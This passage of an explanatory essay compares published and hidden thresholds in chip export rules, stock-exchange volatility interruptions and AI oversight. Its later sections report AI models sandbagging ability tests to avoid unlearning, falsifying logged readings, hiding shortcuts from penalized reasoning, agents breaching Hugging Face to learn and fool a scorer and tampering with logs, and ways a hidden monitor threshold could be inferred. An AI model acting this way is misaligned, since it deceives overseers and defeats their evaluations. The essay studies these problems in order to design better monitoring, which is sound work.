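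BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It could have lowered the threshold for the data rate, but Nvidia might then have reduced the rate again. Instead, it dropped that criterion and relied on quantities closer to the capability it was worried about. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) gives the new thresholds. A chip needed an export license, which the government would normally refuse, in either of two cases:

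- Its total processing performance was at least 4,800.
- Its total processing performance was at least 1,600 and its performance density, which measures performance relative to the chip's size, was at least 5.92.

The density criterion keeps companies from avoiding the first criterion simply by dividing a powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, that the customer puts back together. A chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7, so it needs a license even though its performance is far below 4,800. If the same performance takes up 400 square millimeters, the density is 5 and the chip passes this test. The customer then needs more silicon for the same computing power, which makes a large system more expensive to build.

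Simpson Thacher expected the revised rule to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800 and Intel's Gaudi2. Nvidia responded with three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on both peak performance and performance density. Nvidia had again designed its products around the published numbers, but this time it had to give up processing performance.

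## Exchanges that publish their thresholds and exchanges that withhold them

Nvidia could design its chips around the US export rule because the government had published its thresholds. Stock exchanges do not always publish theirs. Between 2011 and 2015, the Madrid exchange told traders how far each stock's price could move before a volatility interruption, while the Frankfurt exchange kept its thresholds secret. Comparing the two is the closest thing to a field test of hiding a threshold.

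### Frankfurt and Madrid

In *Managing Excess Volatility* (2017), Clapham, Gomber and colleagues compared interruptions in the stocks of each exchange's main index from January 2011 to September 2015. They excluded interruptions close to a scheduled auction or to another interruption, which left 3,271.

Both exchanges used two thresholds for each stock. The static threshold limits how far the price can move from the last auction price, and the dynamic threshold limits how far it can move from the last trade. Suppose a stock's opening auction set a price of €50, its static threshold is 5 percent and its dynamic threshold is 2 percent. An interruption begins if the next trade would be at €47.50 or less. It also begins if the last trade was at €50.50 and the next would be at €49.40, a drop of more than 2 percent.

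In the short auction that replaces normal trading, the exchange displays the price at which the waiting orders would currently trade. Clapham and colleagues measured price variation as the standard deviation of trade prices divided by the average price. The table gives it in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

| | Frankfurt | Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Secret | Published for each stock |
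| Usual static threshold | About 3% (estimated) | 4% to 10% |
| Length of an interruption | 2 to 2.5 minutes | 5 to 5.5 minutes |
| Interruptions studied | 2,337 | 934 |
| Price variation in the 15 minutes before | 36.2 | 48.9 |
| Price variation in the 15 minutes after | 27.8 | 39.2 |
| Fall in price variation | 8.4 (23%) | 9.7 (20%) |

Prices varied less after interruptions on both exchanges. Clapham and colleagues estimated the effect of disclosure with a regression that controlled for the length of the interruption, the width of the threshold and trading conditions beforehand. They estimated that disclosure added 10 basis points to the fall in price variation over 15 minutes (t = 1.06) and about a tenth of that over five minutes (t = 0.07). Neither estimate is statistically significant, which usually requires a t value of about 2 or more. Disclosure also had no significant effect on the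 value of orders waiting near the current price.

Clapham and colleagues concluded that disclosing the thresholds made no difference to how well interruptions worked. Interruptions seemed to calm prices more when they were short, when the thresholds were tight, and when few other stocks had interruptions on the same day.

### A margin of error larger than the effect

The regression is too imprecise to show that disclosure makes no difference. Its estimate of 10 basis points is larger than the average fall in price variation on either exchange. Even with the most favorable rounding, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14 basis points. Publishing the thresholds could therefore have halved the calming effect or more than doubled it without producing a significant result. Over five minutes, the margin of error is at least 15 basis points either way, although price variation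 fell by only 4 to 6.

The main reason is that the study covers only two exchanges. The disclosure variable also indicates whether the exchange is Madrid, so it picks up any other difference between the two that the regression does not measure properly. For instance, Spain was closer to the center of the European debt crisis, and its stocks had a much wider gap between buying and selling prices.

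The length of the interruptions is especially hard to separate from disclosure. Madrid's lasted about three minutes longer, while those on the same exchange rarely differed by more than 30 seconds. Because the regression controls for each stock, and each stock appears on only one exchange, it estimates the effect of an extra second from the small differences within each exchange. Applying that estimate to a three-minute difference magnifies any error in it, so even a small one can greatly distort the comparison between the exchanges.

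Another problem is that the stock controls already account for any lasting difference between Frankfurt's stocks and Madrid's, which leaves almost nothing for the disclosure variable to measure. If the controls are set up in the usual way, the disclosure estimate compares just one baseline stock in Madrid with one in Frankfurt.

The regression does not fully account for the width of the thresholds either. Clapham and colleagues sorted thresholds into low, medium and high separately for each exchange, so a threshold of 5 percent counts as low in Madrid but would be high in Frankfurt.

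### Calm afterward and haste beforehand

Even a precise estimate of this kind would be a poor guide to how traders behave near a threshold. Suppose price variation is normally 40 basis points before an interruption and 30 afterward. If publishing the threshold causes a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before the interruption, the figures might be 50 and 30. The fall would double from 10 basis points to 20, and disclosure would seem to make the interruption more effective when it had only increased the variation beforehand.

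The study also does not compare interruptions with similar price movements that did not lead to one. Markets often calm down after a burst of trading, so some of the fall would probably have happened without an interruption.

The averages that Clapham and colleagues report give a rough picture of trading as prices approached the threshold. At a steady pace, a third of the trades in the 15 minutes before an interruption would have come in the last five. The actual share was 42 percent on both exchanges. By value, the last five minutes accounted for 44 percent of trading in Frankfurt and 42 percent in Madrid. Trading therefore sped up about equally whether or not the exchange had published the threshold.

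This comparison has the same selection problem as studies of price limits, because it leaves out prices that came close to a threshold and turned back. It could also miss a difference in the last few seconds before an interruption. Clapham and colleagues' charts show a sharp jump in the number of trades just before interruptions on both exchanges, but they don't show how much of that jump was a response to the threshold.

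If the similarity is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Traders may have paid little attention to the thresholds on either exchange, or traders in Frankfurt may have known theirs despite the secrecy.

### Working out a hidden threshold

Clapham and colleagues favor the explanation that traders could estimate Frankfurt's thresholds, and they showed how. For each interruption, they took the largest distance between a trade price in the preceding 15 minutes and the last auction price. If the auction price was €50 and the lowest trade before the interruption was at €48.53, the price had fallen 2.94 percent, so the static threshold was probably 3 percent. The estimate tends to be slightly low because the order that would have crossed the threshold triggers the interruption instead of trading immediately.

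Clapham and colleagues checked the method in Madrid, where they knew the true values. More than 81 percent of their estimates were within 0.25 percentage points of the true value. In Frankfurt, 65 percent of the estimates fell between 2.9 and 3.0 percent. Because the estimates varied so little, they expect the method to be even more accurate there. For many of the Frankfurt stocks, the largest estimate was almost exactly 3.9 or 4.5 percent, which suggests that the exchange often chose from a few standard widths.

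Traders can gather this information from interruptions that other people's orders cause, whereas the agent in the earlier model had to fail three times to locate a hidden threshold. The study's 2,337 Frankfurt interruptions average 78 per stock, or roughly one every three weeks, though many clustered during crises.

The 81 percent figure probably overstates how well a trader could predict the next interruption. The method finds a threshold only after the price has reached it, and the exchange may change the threshold before the price gets there again. Frankfurt regularly adjusted its thresholds to each stock's past volatility. It could also widen them at its discretion by declaring a "fast market", although it told traders when it did.

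The method also estimates only the static threshold. When a sudden jump between two trades starts an interruption, the price may still be far from the static threshold, in which case the estimate will be too low. This may explain some of the misses in Madrid. A trader who wanted to predict every interruption would also need to estimate the dynamic threshold.

Clapham and colleagues showed that traders could estimate the thresholds, but did not observe whether they did. Their explanation for finding no disclosure effect is therefore plausible but untested. Disclosure may have had an effect that was too small for their regression to detect.

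### Who secrecy keeps in the dark

Exchanges that hide their thresholds usually say they want to stop people from triggering interruptions on purpose. Suppose a thinly traded stock is at €20.50 and an interruption will begin at €20.60. Someone who knows this could buy enough shares to push the price up by 10 cents and stop normal trading for several minutes, perhaps to keep a rival from completing a large order. If the threshold were hidden, they could not tell how much this would cost.

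But a trader with the money and skill to do this probably also has the data to estimate the threshold. Clapham and colleagues point out that small investors usually lack the data and the experience. Secrecy may therefore hide the threshold mainly from people who could not exploit it, and publishing it would reduce the advantage that professionals have over them.

Wiener Börse, which runs the Vienna stock exchange, uses the same Xetra trading system as Frankfurt and publishes its thresholds. It sets the static and dynamic thresholds separately for each security, reviews them at least once a month, and posts a file of the current values on its website. An exchange can therefore adjust its thresholds often and still publish them.

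Vienna would also be easier to compare with Frankfurt than Madrid is, because its interruptions in continuous trading last two minutes, like Frankfurt's. Researchers would not have to separate the effect of disclosure from that of a three-minute difference in length. The stocks would still differ, however. A stronger test would follow the same stocks on an exchange that started or stopped publishing its thresholds and changed nothing else, and would count how often prices came near a threshold and turned back.

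### Auctions that end at a random moment

An exchange can publish the price that triggers an interruption without revealing when the interruption will end. Frankfurt and Madrid both ended the auctions held during interruptions at a random moment within a 30-second period, which began after two minutes in Frankfurt and after five in Madrid. They did the same with their scheduled auctions.

A random ending makes it riskier to enter an order that the trader plans to cancel. Because the exchange displays the likely auction price, a trader could enter a large buy order to raise that price, wait for others to raise their bids, and cancel at the last second. If the auction is equally likely to end at any moment in a 30-second period, a trader who waits 10 seconds into the period to cancel has a one in three chance of being too late. At 20 seconds, the chance is two in three. A trader who is too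 late has to buy the shares at the inflated price.

Canceling before the period begins avoids this risk, but it gives other traders an average of 15 seconds to notice and change their orders. The agent facing a randomized threshold had a similar incentive, since it did best by staying below the whole range.

Random endings seem to do the market little harm. Interruptions on the same exchange differed in length almost entirely because of the random ending, and these differences had no significant effect on how much prices calmed down. Clapham and colleagues did not test whether random endings reduce manipulation.

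The comparison between Frankfurt and Madrid cannot test Subrahmanyam's suggestion of randomizing the rule that triggers a halt, because neither exchange drew its price thresholds at random. Frankfurt hid its thresholds but kept them fixed long enough for outsiders to estimate them.

### What EU exchanges have to disclose

EU law has allowed exchanges to take either approach. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to publish their policies for managing volatility, but not "the specific parameters of their mechanisms". Exchanges must keep records of those parameters and any changes to them.

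After the 2022 energy crisis, the EU amended the directive underlying this regulation. Under the 2024 version, exchanges have to explain on their websites the circumstances in which they halt or restrict trading and the principles they use to set the main parameters. They report the parameters themselves to national supervisors, who pass them on to ESMA.

ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025) also proposes detailed rules for circuit breakers. ESMA originally wanted exchanges to publish information on how their circuit breakers had been triggered at least once a year. In the consultation, most objections concerned this record of past interruptions. Several respondents feared that the public would misread detailed figures and lose confidence in the market, and some that the figures would help manipulators. One warned that exchanges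 might set their thresholds to avoid frequent interruptions, which would change what circuit breakers do.

ESMA dropped the requirement and asked exchanges to give supervisors qualitative information instead.

| Information | 2017 regulation | 2024 directive and ESMA's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General policy on circuit breakers | Public | Public |
| Principles for setting the thresholds | No separate requirement | Public |
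| Exact thresholds for halts | Exchange may keep them from the public | Exchange reports them to supervisors and need not publish them |
| Width of price limits | Exchange may keep it from the public | Public |
| Record of past interruptions | No requirement to publish | Qualitative information for supervisors |

The fear of manipulation is a weak reason to withhold yearly figures. Clapham and colleagues identified more than 4,000 interruptions from ordinary market data, so professional traders would learn little from an annual summary. The warning that exchanges might change their own behavior is more persuasive. If people took many interruptions as a sign of a badly run market, an exchange could reduce the number by widening its thresholds.

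ESMA's different treatment of halts and price limits makes practical sense. An exchange rejects orders outside a price limit, so a trader can find a hidden limit by sending orders at different prices and seeing which ones the exchange accepts. Somebody has to move the market price to a halt threshold to find it.

The proposal would also require an exchange that may change its thresholds at short notice to warn traders publicly of this, because it may not have time to update its website first.

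ESMA sent its report to the European Commission on April 10, 2025. In October 2025, the Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025) postponed until at least October 1, 2027 a group of detailed rules that the Commission considered non-essential. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non-essential level 2 acts* (2025) counts 115 postponed mandates. The examples it lists include the part of ESMA's report about firms that trade with their clients outside an exchange, but not the circuit-breaker rules. A third part of the report, which limits certain kinds of trading without public quotes, has become law, according to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026).

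The new circuit-breaker rules do not seem to have taken effect. In September 2026, the EU's legal database still listed the 2017 regulation as in force, and ESMA had said the old rules would apply until the new ones replaced them and member states had written the amended directive into national law. Even under the new rules, an exchange could withhold its exact halt thresholds from traders, as long as it gave them to its supervisor.

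## Tests of AI systems that know or can infer a threshold

Traders in Frankfurt could only estimate the exchange's thresholds from past interruptions, but an AI system may find a threshold written in its instructions or in a file it opens while working. If no number is available, it may still infer that it is being graded or monitored and guess where the limit is. Training can also keep a system below a threshold it doesn't know about, by rewarding behavior that stays below it.

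Most of the evidence comes from ability tests, in which the trigger variable is the system's own score. An AI company may restrict a model or hold back its release if the model has dangerous abilities, so a model that predicts this has a reason to score badly. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

### Models that read what a high score would cost

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported in December 2024 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus did worse at multiplication when they had reason to believe that high scores would trigger "unlearning". Unlearning is training that removes a model's knowledge of a subject. The models did worse even when their instructions gave them no particular goal.

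One objection was that the models might have been trying to please developers who seemed to want low scores. Apollo's follow-up, *Ablations for “Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming”*, tested this by changing the consequence of a high score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not underperform when a high score would only make the developers very sad, but it still underperformed when the unlearning was known to make the model more helpful to users. Apollo concluded that the model acted as if it wanted to be released with its abilities intact. The behavior also appeared in physics, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but it was inconsistent when the model could not write out its reasoning first.

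*Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet* extended this to 1,011 consequences. When the prompt called for goal-directed reasoning, accuracy averaged 79 percent, but the scores formed two clusters. Consequences that limited the model's autonomy or abilities lowered accuracy to 18–24 percent in the strongest cases, while those that promised better abilities left it at 96 or 97 percent.

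However, a consequence that lowered scores in arithmetic did not reliably lower them in geography or vocabulary. If the model was taking the consequence into account, its scores should have changed in all three subjects, although differences in difficulty may have hidden the pattern. Both sets of tests changed the consequence of a high score, but they did not show whether scores would change with the threshold.

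### The same threshold with the penalty on either side

OpenAI and Apollo published a larger set of tests in September 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed one of the models, o3, through its training. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a stated threshold would block its release. In a control version with the same threshold, scoring below it would block the release.

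Reasoning about being tested became more common as o3's ability training went on, but only in the version that penalized high scores. Mentioning a test and a threshold was therefore not enough to produce this reasoning. The version that penalized low scores is a better control than a test with no threshold, because the two versions differ mainly in which side of the threshold carries the penalty. The comparison covers what o3 wrote in its reasoning and does not show where its scores fell.

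OpenAI also compared a version of o3 from late in its capability training with the released version, which had further training, including safety training. The table gives the share of samples for this test and for another in which the model kept a log of readings that exceeded a required limit.

| Test and behavior | Late in ability training | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| High scores block release: o3 underperforms | 1.7% | 10.8% |
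| High scores block release: o3 reasons about grading or oversight | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Readings exceed a limit: o3 misbehaves, for instance by falsifying the log | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Readings exceed a limit: o3 reasons about grading or oversight | 54.9% | 2.7% |

The released o3 underperformed in slightly more than one in ten samples, about six times as often as the earlier version. An average over all samples would hide most of this underperformance, just as a simple count of short positions hid the minority of investors who avoided publicity.

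OpenAI found that o3 kept underperforming across many changes to the test, and that it seemed at least partly motivated by the threat to its release or abilities. Other researchers have argued that o3 may have been confused about what its developers wanted, and the dispute is not settled.

The log test is closer to the pollution audits in Gujarat, because the model could leave the underlying readings as they were and change only the record. The model's instructions pushed it hard to pursue a goal, so the 95.2 percent measures o3's behavior under pressure, not how often it would do the same in ordinary work. OpenAI is also unsure whether the fall to 0.7 percent means that the released model learned to behave well for good reasons or that it still reasons about oversight without writing it down.

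### A threshold that reads like an instruction

DeepSeek R1 came closest to aiming for the threshold itself. In an arithmetic test where scoring above 50 percent would lead to unlearning, its written reasoning included a plan to "intentionally answer 5 correctly and 5 incorrectly", which would have given it the highest score that did not trigger unlearning.

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson examined whether R1 had misunderstood the task. They added a sentence saying that the test was meant to accurately measure the model's maximum mathematical ability. R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs (34.9 percent). More thorough changes to the test reduced the rate to 6.3 percent.

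In its reasoning, R1 often acknowledged the added sentence but gave more weight to the note about consequences, arguing that it had to avoid being too good at arithmetic "to be deployed". This could express a preference for being released. But a model told that a developer is assessing its fitness for release, and that only models scoring 50 percent or less will be released, may also treat that limit as part of the specification, much as a contractor might build to 9.9 meters to comply with a 10-meter height limit.

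Under either explanation, the threshold changes the model's behavior, and a company that relies on the score would underestimate the model. Clearer instructions should help if the model has misread the note, but a model that is protecting itself may need different training or a test it cannot recognize.

Some models hardly change their scores when a plain note says that high scores will lead to unlearning. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, tested three older models with such a note and with a control note saying that low scores would lead to unlearning. In arithmetic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same with both notes. Llama 3.3 70B scored 98.2 percent with the control note and 93.8 percent when high scores carried the penalty. Chaudhary counts this as no change, but with 600 samples for each note, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due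 to chance.

Much more alarming wording lowered the three models' arithmetic scores to between 4 and 27 percent. GPT-4o-mini got 4 percent right, far below the threshold in its version, which was three correct answers in ten. It may have been leaving a wide margin, as an agent should when it can't predict its score, or the wording may have pushed it toward wrong answers.

Someone who guesses on questions with four options gets about 25 percent right, so getting only 4 percent right requires knowing most of the answers and avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use the same logic to identify patients who are faking memory loss. But a model that doesn't score below chance may still be underperforming on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which can make their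 results look like ignorance.

### Newer models and hidden ability

Apollo Research has continued to run tests of this kind before OpenAI releases a model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing abilities it could use for a long-term goal. It also submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than o3, and the goals in its instructions strongly affected how often it was deceptive. A model with a stated long-term goal has more reason to protect its abilities, so these results are weaker evidence of what GPT-5 would do without one.

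Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo's July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. That conclusion covers deception and sabotage in general, and it could be true even if a model held back near a threshold as often as its predecessors did.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in the ability tests that inform its release decisions. *Sandbagging*, a summary of its work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that another Claude model graded 1,000 test transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. Of these, 403 came from the final model. The other 597 came from a version trained only to be helpful, which Anthropic used for biology because ordinary models often refuse such questions, and refusals also lower test scores.

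Transcripts from real tests don't contain the artificial note about unlearning. But a grader can detect deliberate underperformance only if the transcript shows signs of it, and a plausible arithmetic error looks the same whether or not the model made it on purpose.

Because a model may underperform on purpose, an investigator needs a second measure of ability that the model cannot easily control. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes experiments that add random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Noise normally makes a model steadily worse, but a model that is underperforming on purpose may improve, because the noise can disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability. Further training on a few good answers can also bring back abilities that researchers had trained a model to show only when given a password.

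Suppose a model scores 48 percent on a test with a threshold of 50. If adding a little noise raises its score to 80 percent, 48 was not its limit. If the noise only lowers its score, the result is less clear, since the noise may have failed to disrupt any underperformance.

### Limits that a system has to work out

Real overseers rarely tell a model the exact threshold. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model first answers a survey about itself in private. It then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if it seems too eager for power. The model isn't told how much eagerness the board will accept, so if it wants the upgrades, it has to guess.

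In this test, o3 reasoned more about oversight as its ability training progressed, and it considered a wider range of guesses about what would earn a reward. Its rate of misbehavior fluctuated but ended close to where it began, so paying more attention to a hidden limit did not lead it to try to get around the limit more often.

Across tests of o3's conduct, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during training to improve its abilities. That training did not include tests of conduct. In tests of its abilities, the share stayed at zero.

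A model can also show restraint because it suspects that it is being monitored. In one transcript, o3 was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that somebody could see it doing so, and decided to comply. This would count as a success for the monitor, but OpenAI worries that a system with this habit will behave well only when it expects somebody to be watching.

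*What Lies Beyond Perception* gives an example of how much this expectation can matter. A model was instructed to do its best but found a developer's note that gave it an incentive to underperform. Deleting a phrase about monitoring from its instructions restored its full performance. The incentive alone was apparently not enough to make it underperform, although deleting the phrase may have changed more than the model's belief about who was watching.

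Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI had people review cases flagged by an automated search. The reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's replies in another sample. These figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

### Training under a cost limit

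A system can also settle at a threshold because of how developers trained it. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a cost within a limit. OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks released in 2019, became a common way to study this. Its robots earn reward for tasks such as reaching a goal and incur costs for unsafe events such as touching a hazard.

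If going faster, taking shortcuts or accepting more risk earns more reward, an agent well below the limit is giving up reward for nothing. Training pushes it upward until the limit stops it. A standard method is to charge the agent a price λ for each unit of cost, so that it maximizes

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and to adjust the price after each round of training:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (cost − limit))

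Here η is a small number that controls how fast the price changes. The price rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. It can stop changing only when the cost equals the limit, or when the price is zero and the agent has no use for the rest of its allowance.

Suppose a warehouse robot chooses a speed x from 0 to 10. It earns 20x − x² points a day and bumps into things x² times a day on average. Without a limit, it chooses 10, earns 100 points and has 100 bumps. With a penalty of λ points per bump, its best speed is 10/(1 + λ). If the limit is 25 bumps a day and the penalty is 0.5, the robot chooses a speed of 6.7 and has 44 bumps, so the penalty goes up. At a penalty of 1.5, it has only 16 bumps, so the penalty comes down. The penalty settles at 1, where the robot has exactly 25 bumps.

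| Limit on average bumps | Final price λ | Speed | Points per day | Average bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 25 | 1 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| 36 | 0.67 | 6 | 84 | 36 |
| 150 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Training has made the robot's behavior follow the limit wherever the limit matters, so the robot doesn't have to know the number. If the warehouse later lowered the limit from 25 to 16 without retraining the robot, the robot would still have 25 bumps a day.

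A limit on an average also produces a different pattern from a monitor that checks every case. If the number of bumps varies from day to day, an average of 25 leaves many days above 25 and many below, so a count of days would show no gap just above the limit. Suppose instead that the robot loses all its points for any day with more than 25 bumps, and that the daily number is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 of the average. The robot then does best with an average of 20, which earns about 69 points and never crosses the threshold. An average of 21 would earn about 64, because the robot would lose its points on one day in ten.

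The mathematics predicts where an agent should end up if training works well. In practice, training may stop before the penalty has settled, or the agent may exceed the limit during training.

Ordinary training against a monitor can have a similar effect even if no one has set a cost limit. Suppose an agent has two equally productive ways to misbehave, and the monitor scores one 85 for suspicion and the other 79. If the company penalizes everything that scores 80 or above, training will make the first rarer and may make the second more common. OpenAI notes that companies turn misbehavior they catch in deployed models into tests and train models to do better on them, which could repeatedly favor models that misbehave only where a monitor will not catch it.

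Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In this example, the framework could help separate the effect of the monitor's penalty from other reasons the habit that scores 79 might spread.

### A penalty on reasoning and a search for the scorer

Two findings from 2026 are easy to mistake for evidence about thresholds. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines what happens when training penalizes a model's visible reasoning about shortcuts (ways of getting credit without doing the task properly). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results, which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

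During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the 26 percent applies to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

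This is good evidence that training can change a measured variable without improving the underlying conduct. But the two runs differed in whether the penalty could affect the reasoning at all. Google did not test whether the model's reasoning changed when a cutoff moved, so the result cannot show whether the model would have stopped just short of a cutoff.

The second finding comes from an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days working on ways to make the scorer accept their cheats, and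 some tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although each was supposed to be isolated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents attacked the platform to learn how the scorer worked.

This incident shows that agents will sometimes work hard to learn a scoring rule they haven't been told, and that they may share what they find with each other. But these agents were trying to get their results accepted, not to keep a number below a limit, and there was no comparison group with a different rule. The incident supports the assumption that a hidden threshold may not stay hidden, but it doesn't show what agents would do once they knew the threshold.

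### Moving the threshold between identical runs

The decisive test would give the same model the same questions and instructions many times, changing only the threshold. A score above 30 percent would lead to unlearning in some runs, while in others the threshold would be 50, 70 or 99 percent. If the model is trying to stay below the threshold, its scores should rise as the threshold rises.

Suppose a model can answer 95 percent of the questions. The table shows the scores to expect from four kinds of model.

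| Stated threshold | Ignores the note | Stays just within the threshold | Fails on purpose whatever the number | Gets half right as a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 70% | 95% | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| 99% | 95% | 95% | 10% | 50% |

DeepSeek R1's plan to get five answers right and five wrong fits both the second and the last kind, because 50 percent is both the threshold and a natural compromise. Only a threshold away from 50 percent can distinguish the two kinds. The 99 percent version is a useful control because DeepSeek R1 could do its best there without triggering anything.

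A model's score might also move toward any number the model reads. To check for this, researchers could run each version twice more, once with the penalty on low scores, as OpenAI did, and once with a number that has no consequences, such as the average score of earlier models. A model that lowers its score only to avoid a penalty should do its best in both runs.

Researchers should also look at the full distribution of scores. If 10.8 percent of runs underperform, as in the released o3, raising the threshold from 30 to 70 percent would raise the average score by only about 4 points, even if all those runs followed the threshold exactly. The underperforming runs' own scores would rise by 40 points. With 200 runs at each threshold, about 22 would underperform, enough to detect a shift that large. Researchers could also apply the density test at each threshold, but they would need many more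 runs.

AI models are probably able to adjust their scores around a threshold. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) showed that prompts can make both leading and smaller models aim for specific scores on an ability test, but in that experiment people told the models what to aim for. The decisive test would change only the point at which somebody will step in and check whether the model chooses its own target.

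Nobody seems to have published a test that changes only the threshold's value. OpenAI's comparison comes closest, but it keeps the same threshold and moves the penalty from one side to the other. Chaudhary's stronger notes used different thresholds, but the rest of the wording changed too, so either change could have caused the differences in scores.

The same design would work for monitors. Researchers could give an agent identical tasks with a stated monitor threshold of 60 in some runs and 80 in others, while keeping the monitor the same. If the agent's suspicion scores rose with the threshold, they would know that it was responding to the number. They would also need a separate record of what the agent did, since a lower score alone does not mean less harm. To answer a similar question with the tests in which models falsify readings, researchers would only have to change the legal limit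 and see whether the invented values moved with it.

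## Whether to publish, hide or randomize the thresholds of AI monitors

Companies already have to set monitor thresholds, although nobody seems to have tested decisively whether AI systems behave differently near a threshold they know. The main policies differ in how much they burden a well-behaved system, how much they help a badly behaved one, how many reviews they require and how much outsiders can check.

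| Policy | Loss to a well-behaved system | Gain to a badly behaved one | Reviews | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the value | Small, since it knows which actions will wait for a reviewer | The exact limit | Depends on the value | The value, and whether the company keeps to it |
| Publish only the method | Some useful work, if it avoids anything that might score high | Knowledge of what the monitor looks for | Depends on the value | The design but not the setting |
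| Publish nothing and keep a fixed value | More useful work, since it also has to guess what looks suspicious | Nothing at first, then the exact limit if it finds it | Depends on the value | Nothing without confidential access |
| Redraw the value for each action and publish the range | Consistency, since the same action may pass one day and wait the next | Only the range | About as many as a fixed value in mid-range, or more if most scores are low | The range and, from later records, the draws |

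### What secrecy costs and how long it lasts

In Ghalme and colleagues' lending example, honest borrowers lost their loans because they guessed the bank's cutoff wrongly. An honest AI agent usually has less to lose. If a reviewer approves its action after ten minutes, not knowing the threshold has only caused a ten-minute delay. The loss is much greater if crossing the threshold shuts the agent down, or if the agent gives up useful repairs to avoid crossing it. A company can reduce these losses without publishing the threshold by explaining what kinds of action look suspicious and letting the agent ask for approval first.

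How long a threshold stays secret depends on what an agent learns from each attempt. When a monitor blocks actions in real time, the agent finds out at once that its score was too high, and it can locate a fixed threshold from a few such results. When the company scores logged actions days later, the agent learns nothing. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it knew of gaps in its after-the-fact monitoring but thought the model was unlikely to exploit them, because the model did not know about them and had no feedback to learn from. When Anthropic asked the model to guess the most important weaknesses, it did not name them.

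A fixed secret threshold is therefore easier to justify when a monitor flags actions for later review than when it blocks them. Drawing a new threshold each time is more useful for blocking, because a failed attempt then reveals little about the next threshold. This conclusion is based on models and on how easily outsiders could estimate Frankfurt's thresholds, not on tests of AI agents.

None of the four policies helps much if the company also trains the agent on the monitor's verdicts, since training can favor actions that score just under a threshold the agent has never seen. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that Anthropic built after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic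 modified the classifier for use in training so that the model would not be rewarded for evading it.

### When reviewers can read only fifty cases

A shortage of reviewers can make a threshold unpredictable even if nobody randomizes it deliberately. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of its internal traffic in April. A second stage discarded most of the flags and passed on the most worrying cases, and researchers read about 50 records of agent activity a week.

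If researchers always read the 50 worst cases each week, the number of reviews stays fixed, but the score a case needs to be read depends on the other cases that week. They might read a case scoring 85 in a quiet week but not in a busy one, so the company could not publish the cutoff in advance.

Tan and Yim's cap of two audits per group worked in the same way. Each cheater's risk of being audited fell as more people cheated, and this weakness would carry over to AI monitors. A company can counter it by adding reviews whenever the number of flags rises.

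### Is a threshold like a key?

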